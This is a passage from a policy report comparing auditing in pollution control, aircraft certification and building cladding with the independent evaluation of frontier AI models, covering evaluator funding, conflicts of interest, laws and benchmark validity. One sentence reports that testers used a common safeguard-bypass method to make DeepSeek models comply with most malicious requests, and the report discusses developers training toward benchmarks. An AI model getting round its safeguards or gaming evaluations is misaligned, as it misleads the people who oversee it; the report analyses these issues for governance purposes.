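But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Before the trial, plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator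 did not act on them.

### The new rules

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
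3. Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, which are repeat measurements by a second party. They went unannounced to a random 20% of the places that auditors had visited, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

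If an auditor falsified the results of ten visits, there was about an 89% chance that at least one of those visits would be back-checked. The researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year, but auditors may have expected to lose the work.

### Reported and true pollution

To measure auditors' honesty under both sets of rules, the researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old rules. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of plants in both groups, measuring the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same procedures. Auditors had no warning that their work at plants under the old rules might be checked, and those results affected nobody's pay. Emissions vary from day to day, so a pair of readings can differ even when the auditor is honest, but over hundreds of pairs these differences should roughly cancel out.

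Overall, the auditors' errors favoured the plants. The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney smoke, was 150 mg per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
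| Particulate readings just below the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False passes, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The share of false passes is the share of readings that met the limit in audits minus the share that met it in back-checks. Each plant had several readings, so these are shares of readings rather than of plants.

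Many auditors probably wrote down a number just below the limit without measuring anything. Plants knew the date of an audit in advance, so some may have run more cleanly that day, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. But cleaner running would not explain why auditors reported fewer very low particulate readings than the back-checks found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to meet the limit under the new rules. This difference within firms shows that the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

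### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

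Pollution seems to have fallen only in roughly the highest fifth of readings. The share of readings that met the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore exposed the worst polluters to a serious risk of these penalties, but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

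The researchers also tested extra government inspections, and described the test in a companion report for one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Retired staff of the regulator raised the number of inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly.

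Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The estimate of benefits depends on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

### Which part did the work?

The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the flat fee and the back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part needs the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and without an adequate fee, an honest auditor would lose money. Their argument is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

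Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during 2009, probably because plants were polluting less. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump under the old rules. But the bonus was not assigned at random, and auditors also learned around then how accurate their first-year readings had been, which may have made some of them more careful.

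Gujarat also had conditions that made honest auditing easier and more useful. The pollution limit was a number, and two teams with the same instruments could check whether a plant met it. The regulator could close plants, and about 10% of those in the trial had had their water or power cut off at least once in the year before it began. Even so, about 30% of plants filed no audit in either year of the trial under the new rules, much as under the old ones, and better incentives for auditors could not improve reporting on those plants.

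Duflo and colleagues recommended that the regulator assign auditors at random every year, pay for back-checks and set fixed fees. According to J-PAL, a research network they belong to, Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental auditors in 2015. The trial's results might not carry over to a version without back-checks or an adequate fee. The researchers had also warned that the effect might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

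### A common fund for AI evaluation

Proposals for AI evaluation often include safeguards that Gujarat already had under the old rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, suggests that rotation can stop evaluators from becoming too familiar with a developer. Rotation may help with that, but Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a client, and 29% of readings were still false passes. An auditor who had to give up one client could still use a reputation for leniency to win the next.

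*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels of the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company.

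The plan keeps Gujarat's central pool and takes the choice of assessor away from the company. It does not include random assignment, back-checks or a bonus for accuracy, so assessors would depend on the fund's managers for future work. A single developer could no longer punish a strict assessor, but developers would supply most of the fund's money and have a say in how it was run. If they all preferred lenient assessors, its managers might come to prefer them too. The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence on this risk, because the researchers' funders, not the plants, supplied the money in its pool.

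There is no sign that developers have set up such a fund. The closest thing is the AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie suggested expanding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), its latest 11 recipients received more than $5 million in total. The grants fund safety research, and an assessor cannot count on them to pay for testing each new model.

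Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. The regulator's pool is closest to the Gujarat design. The advantage of insurers is that they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though only for harms their policies cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options, because there is so little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still treated how to collect and distribute such funds as a research question.

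Brundage and colleagues also propose an official body to oversee AI auditors. It could inspect their work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would essentially be a back-check. Governments would first have to create the body.

Governments may require AI audits before they settle who chooses and pays the auditors. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Gujarat's audits were mandatory too, and plants needed a report whether or not it was true. This created a market in which the cheapest auditors were those who took no measurements. Governments would do better to settle who chooses and pays AI evaluators before they require every developer to hire one.

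### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have meanwhile written rules for themselves. METR, SecureBio and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from the same month, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the research group that chairs the Forum. As Dave and colleagues summarise it, the standard covers access to models, payments that depend on the findings, and recusal of evaluators who have a conflict of interest. It also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer.

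The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, applies similar principles to outsiders who work inside a developer. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business or reward it for particular findings. Evaluators should control what they write. The letter also calls for each developer to bring in several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

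Under these conditions, as under Gujarat's flat fee, evaluators' pay does not depend on their verdict. But the developer still chooses the evaluators. Readers can compare the findings of several evaluators, though this is weaker than a back-check, because two groups that use different methods can honestly disagree.

The conditions are voluntary. Leading AI companies have recently called for embedded evaluators, which the letter welcomed, and OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release, but neither step commits a company to the Forum's terms.

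In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critic of the Forum argues that AEF-1's terms are too weak because they overlook evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces financial and staff links between the Forum's 12 members and the AI industry. For example, one member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy.

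Such links exist partly because few people have the necessary skills, and they do not show that anyone softened a finding. The objection about future access is harder to answer, because disclosure and recusal do not address it. The Gujarat trial addressed the same problem by no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

### A lottery with few entrants

Random assignment was easy to arrange in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same work and more volunteered than the trial needed. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in safety evaluation of leading AI models had a few hundred full-time staff in total. Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20. Many of these organisations also specialise in one kind of risk, so a simple lottery could assign experts on deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses.

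Drawing lots separately for each kind of risk would solve that problem, but only where at least two groups are competent to assess the risk. Two are enough to remove the reward for leniency, because each has an even chance of getting the next job whatever it wrote in its last report.

Giving developers a veto would do more damage than having a short list of eligible evaluators. If three evaluators are eligible and the developer may reject one, it can reject the strictest every time, and each evaluator learns not to be the strictest. Developers have legitimate concerns about security and evaluators who work for competitors. They could raise these before the draw, and someone else could decide whether an objection is valid.

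A random assignment can also cover more than one model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. An AI evaluator could similarly be assigned to one developer for two years, long enough to learn its systems and cover several releases.

If only one group has the expertise to run an evaluation, a regulator could still assign the back-check at random. The specialist would run the main evaluation, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of it on the same version of the model. Following written instructions takes less expertise than designing the test, so university researchers could do much of this work. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they had no future business to protect. The developer would have to keep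 the tested version available, and the specialist would have to record its methods and scores in enough detail for the second team to reproduce them.

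## Regulators that rely on the maker's tests: aircraft and building cladding

A back-check needs people who can repeat the maker's tests but don't work for the maker. When such people are scarce, a regulator may ask the maker's own staff to check on its behalf. This practice is called delegation, and American aviation has relied on it for more than 50 years.

### Why Boeing's engineers sign for the government

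Nobody may sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the design meets its safety rules. The law lets the agency delegate many of these findings to qualified outsiders, including the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had about 1,500 such delegates during the 737 MAX's certification. It paid and supervised them, but they signed their findings on the FAA's behalf.

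*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, or about one employee for every 33 Boeing staff authorized to act for the FAA. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

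Delegation saves the government a lot of money. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than any official could.

The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and keep anything novel or critical to safety for itself. But failures in its oversight led it to miss the flaws in the 737 MAX's new flight-control system, as Gates reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (2021). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

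### A hazard rating that assumed quick pilots

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail, without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

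Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its likely effects. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however rare the fault. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. A falsely high sensor reading once in a million flight hours would be ten times rarer than the limit for a major failure but a thousand times more frequent than the limit for a catastrophic one. The major rating therefore allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor for MCAS.

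The rating depended on how fast pilots were assumed to react, just as a plug-in hybrid's official emissions depend on the assumed share of electric driving. FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its delegates knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

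Four seconds may be reasonable for a crew facing one clear fault, but on the MAX a false sensor reading could also set off several other warnings. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, noted that FAA guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that the crews in the two fatal accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

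### What Boeing left out

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate approved the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and by 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders.

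In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing changed MCAS so it could also activate at lower speeds. It also raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot knew about it.

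Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in test flights. This is partly right. According to Courthouse News, FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the changes.

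The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA's certification engineers examined the software in detail only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. On that flight, a false sensor reading activated MCAS more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, before Boeing had finished fixing the software. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

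The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Companies and officials could follow the rules and still approve a dangerous design. But Boeing also admitted that year that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

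In December 2015, one of Boeing's delegates asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another Boeing employee, who advised the delegates, asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong, and a colleague answered, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down. None of this reached the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

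### The 2020 law and Boeing's delegates since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check assumptions about how pilots will behave. It also approves each delegate individually, and delegates may talk to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with delegates can face penalties.

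A test run by the regulator is not necessarily independent of the manufacturer. While the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests too.

In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised how its delegates were managed and had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery date, although the delegate had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

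Two weeks later the FAA partly restored Boeing's right to certify that each newly built 737 MAX or 787 is safe to fly. FAA inspectors and Boeing's delegates were to issue these certificates in alternate weeks. If the inspectors find many more defects than the delegates do, the delegates are probably too lenient. Earlier that year the FAA had also given Boeing a three-year renewal of its wider authority to use delegates.

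An audit also found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories that limit its ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. Of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021, two are still listed as open. One is to update the FAA's rule for certifying new technology added to an old design, as MCAS was to the 737.

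### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with combustible insulation and plastic-cored aluminium panels. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that three manufacturers of such products had misled the market about their safety, each by a different method.

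Arconic made the panels, which could be riveted flat or folded into hollow trays called cassettes. French fire tests that began in 2004 showed that the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the riveted panels. Arconic withheld this result from the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products. In 2008 the board issued a certificate that presented the panels as meeting a British standard for surfaces. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes, which made up most of the panels on Grenfell Tower.

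Celotex, which made most of the insulation, arranged its fire test to get a pass. In this test, a laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high and lights a large fire at its base. The wall fails if, within the first 15 minutes, sensors higher up get more than 600°C hotter than at the start for at least 30 seconds. Celotex's first wall failed in early 2014. In the second, the company put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the sensors, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, so a builder who followed the report would have put up a different wall from the one that passed.

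Kingspan made a small part of the insulation. The product had passed a large-scale test in 2005, but Kingspan then changed it and kept using the old result. Walls containing the newer version failed tests badly in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan also presented one successful test of a complete wall as evidence that builders could use the insulation in other walls on tall buildings. It withdrew the 2005 test report in 2020.

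The Celotex test took place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. BRE's staff could see the wall they were testing, whereas official laboratories missed Volkswagen's defeat device because its software responded to their standard test. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit in Celotex's scheme and that its staff had given manufacturers improper advice on how to pass. It also found signs that BRE sometimes put keeping existing customers ahead of rigour and public safety. Like the rating agencies, BRE depended on repeat business from the companies whose products it judged.

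The companies dispute parts of this account. Arconic denies misleading anyone or selling an unsafe product. Kingspan has apologised for past failings but says they did not cause the fire. Celotex points to later tests in which the wall described in its marketing met the criteria. If so, the wall may not have needed the boards to pass, but nobody could have known that from the 2014 report.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also certify products. Manufacturers would have to give it the full testing history of each product, and each certificate would include all the test results that supported it. These rules would have exposed Arconic's missing result and Kingspan's failed tests.

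In February 2025 the British government accepted 49 of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a product might be slow to admit a mistake, but the decision leaves testing and certification with organisations that compete for manufacturers' business. The government published plans for the new regulator in December 2025 and moved the existing regulator for tall buildings into a separate body the following month. The full reform needs new legislation.

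### From the maker's file to the official record

In both aircraft and cladding, an authority with little evidence of its own accepted a manufacturer's account of its product and issued a certificate that others relied on. Airlines relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, and architects relied on certificates for cladding and insulation. Local Authority Building Control, which represents British councils' building inspectors, accepted wording suggested by Kingspan and Celotex and issued certificates with important errors for both companies' insulation. Each official document made the manufacturer's claims look more reliable, although nobody had checked them again.

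More staff and data would have helped, but both governments also ignored evidence they had. In 2001 BRE tested plastic-cored panels for the British government, and the panels burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules. In the United States, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. A regulator needs to be willing to act on its evidence, as the FDA was when it re-analysed a company's cancer trial and refused full approval.

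Supporters of delegation can cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while making more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation was already widespread, so it is compatible with very safe flying. But the record covers American airlines rather than American-made aircraft, so it excludes the 346 deaths on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, which are foreign. It is also better evidence for delegating the approval of familiar technology, on which engineers have decades of data, than for delegating the approval of something new.

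Full government testing would not guarantee a better result. After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of MCAS that found gaps in Boeing's submissions but no breach of the rules. The better case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers should do most of the work, provided they can report concerns safely and the regulator examines the few assumptions the result depends on. The 2020 law tries to achieve this.

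### Who must test frontier AI

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. The main laws let developers test their own models and require them to report something about the results to the authorities or the public. Governments also have institutes that run their own tests, mostly by agreement with the developers.

| Arrangement | Who designs the tests | Who runs them | Who sees the results |
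|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's rules, and outside evaluators | The developer and outside evaluators it appoints, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office gets a report, and the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it wishes | The public gets summaries, and a state office gets reports on incidents and internal use |
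| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it wishes | The public gets summaries, and a state office gets incident reports |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | The government has early access | Not public |
| British and US institutes | The institute | The institute | The institute and usually the developer, and the public if the institute publishes |

The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

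Under that chapter, developers must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. A developer may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call for applicants that stays open for 20 working days is an example of an adequate search.

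Both exceptions are understandable, since some new models differ little from old ones and few people can do this work. But the exception for similar models resembles the treatment of the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft the FAA had already approved. The developer makes the initial case that the two models are alike, and it may not yet know about an important difference between them. The Code also lets the developer choose the evaluator.

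Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can therefore check a developer's report independently, but the law does not require it to test every model.

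California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that described a test the way Celotex did could break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

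New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since it was amended earlier this year, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither state requires anyone outside the company to repeat a test.

The US federal government has more influence over AI releases than its laws suggest. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New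 De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials design their own tests or mainly review the developer's.

Government institutes can design and run tests of a public model without its developer's help. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own computers. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. The result is useful, but public testers can also have an interest in the outcome. The centre also works to promote American AI, and it chose the comparison.

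Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine kinds of audit, mostly in the United States, including aircraft certification, cyber security at nuclear plants and company accounts. Governments were more involved where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. All of these conditions apply to advanced AI, so the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They did not measure how well each system worked. They class aviation as a field where the government is heavily involved at every stage, but the MAX shows that officials may still do little of the checking themselves.

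Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider the first level the best of current practice, but auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An AI developer could therefore withhold a result like the ten-second reaction time from even a good auditor today.

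Britain's AISI can avoid part of this problem by producing its own evidence. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and has over 100 technical staff, more than four times the number of engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. But British law doesn't require developers to give it models before release.

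## What each safeguard needs, and whether AI evaluation supplies it

Researchers at West Virginia University could expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating partly because they didn't need the company's permission to drive its cars. Safeguards in other industries worked where conditions like this held, and six such conditions matter most for AI.

| Condition | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
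| Someone other than the maker can measure the quantity | Any competent laboratory can measure the NOx in exhaust, and anyone can see a bond default |
| Outsiders can get the product and test it without permission | Researchers drove ordinary Volkswagens around California |
| The product tested is the product in use | Fuel meters record what customers' cars burn on the road |
| Someone other than the maker sets the limit | Gujarat's factories faced a legal limit for particulates |
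| Enough competent assessors have deep access | FDA staff re-analysed the patient records from Amgen's cancer trial |
| A false claim costs more than it gains | Volkswagen paid about $34,000 for each American car |

AI evaluation fully meets none of the six, but some of the gaps are much wider than others.

### Grams per kilometre and refusals per prompt

Engineers disagree about how to drive a car during an emissions test, but they agree on the unit of measurement, grams of NOx per kilometre. They can multiply that figure by the distance driven to get the amount of pollution released. Most AI safety benchmarks have no agreed unit, and their scores do not convert into an amount of harm.

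HELM Safety, a suite of tests from Stanford, combines five datasets into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines the four that seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the models in the suite pass an average of 92 to 94% of the items, so these datasets can no longer separate the models. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, is 67%. Its 398 usable prompts consist of 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests wrapped in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

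A model that reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts but refuses everything else would score 75%. A model that refuses the copyright prompts but helps with 100 of the direct requests would get the same score, though few people would call the two equally safe.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 AI models. They fitted statistical models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one number per AI model predicted about as well as a forecast that gave every actual outcome a 72% probability. A version with three numbers per AI model, one for each type of prompt, reached 77%. The improvement is modest but far larger than the variation between repeated runs, so HarmBench's single score mixes several qualities.

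Different benchmarks for the same quality should at least rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with one another. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

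They also found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A typical question describes two people and asks which is strong, without giving enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report for a new commercial model.

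If two instruments for measuring NOx ranked the same cars in unrelated orders, a regulator would reject at least one of them. Desai and colleagues are more cautious about rejecting bias benchmarks that disagree, because "bias" may cover several real qualities that aren't correlated. If so, the benchmarks could disagree without being badly made, but a buyer who saw only one score could still misread it.

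Scores also don't show how often a failure would occur in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly report the share of prompts passed or failed. It suggests multiplying a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, about seven times as many. But sexual requests were also about 120 times as common, so failures on them would be about 800 times as frequent. (The table in the paper implies a smaller factor, apparently because of a multiplication error.) This calculation still counts every failure equally, though an answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one with sexual content.

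Many benchmark papers also omit basic statistical checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 such papers, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Tests of what a model can do come closer to the car industry's standard. A model either breaks into AISI's simulated company network or fails to, and another team with the same network could check the result. Tests of what a model tends to do, such as deceive its user, depend much more on the scenarios the tester invents and who grades the answers.

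### Secret questions in a simulated market

Evaluators often keep questions secret to stop developers from training for a test. Dave and colleagues built their simulation of six developers and 51 groups of consumers around this choice, and the results are less reassuring than one might expect.

The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each standing for about a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and an evaluator publishes their scores. Consumers, funders, a regulator and the media then react. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, the funders and the regulator, and in another they all follow fixed rules. Dave and colleagues compared a market with 13 public benchmarks to one where all 13 were secret, and measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it best matched.

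When language models were in charge, keeping questions secret narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). Under fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine. This happened because the secret questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones.

In a simplified example, a medical benchmark gives 65% of its marks for knowledge and 35% for reasoning, so a model that scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning gets 67 overall. If the secret questions happen to split the marks 45% to 55%, the same model gets 71, although doctors would find it no more useful. Developers in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning because most of the benchmarks rewarded it, so this kind of shift inflated their scores. When the researchers kept the weighting the same and changed only how the evaluator reported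 results, the consistent pattern disappeared.

Dave and colleagues call their simulation "a laboratory, not a crystal ball". They chose by hand what each benchmark rewards and estimated what each group of consumers wants. With a different starting set of benchmarks and fixed rules, secrecy no longer widened the gap for the clinical and legal tests. When they counted only consumers who care a lot about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing the gap and widening it. The simulation leaves out developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities.

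Nobody can run the real experiment, because true ability can't be observed and no market has kept its benchmarks fixed while changing how secret they were. An evaluator therefore can't use the simulation to predict how much secrecy will help. The simulation does suggest checking whether the secret questions reward the same abilities as the published ones.

### Getting hold of the model

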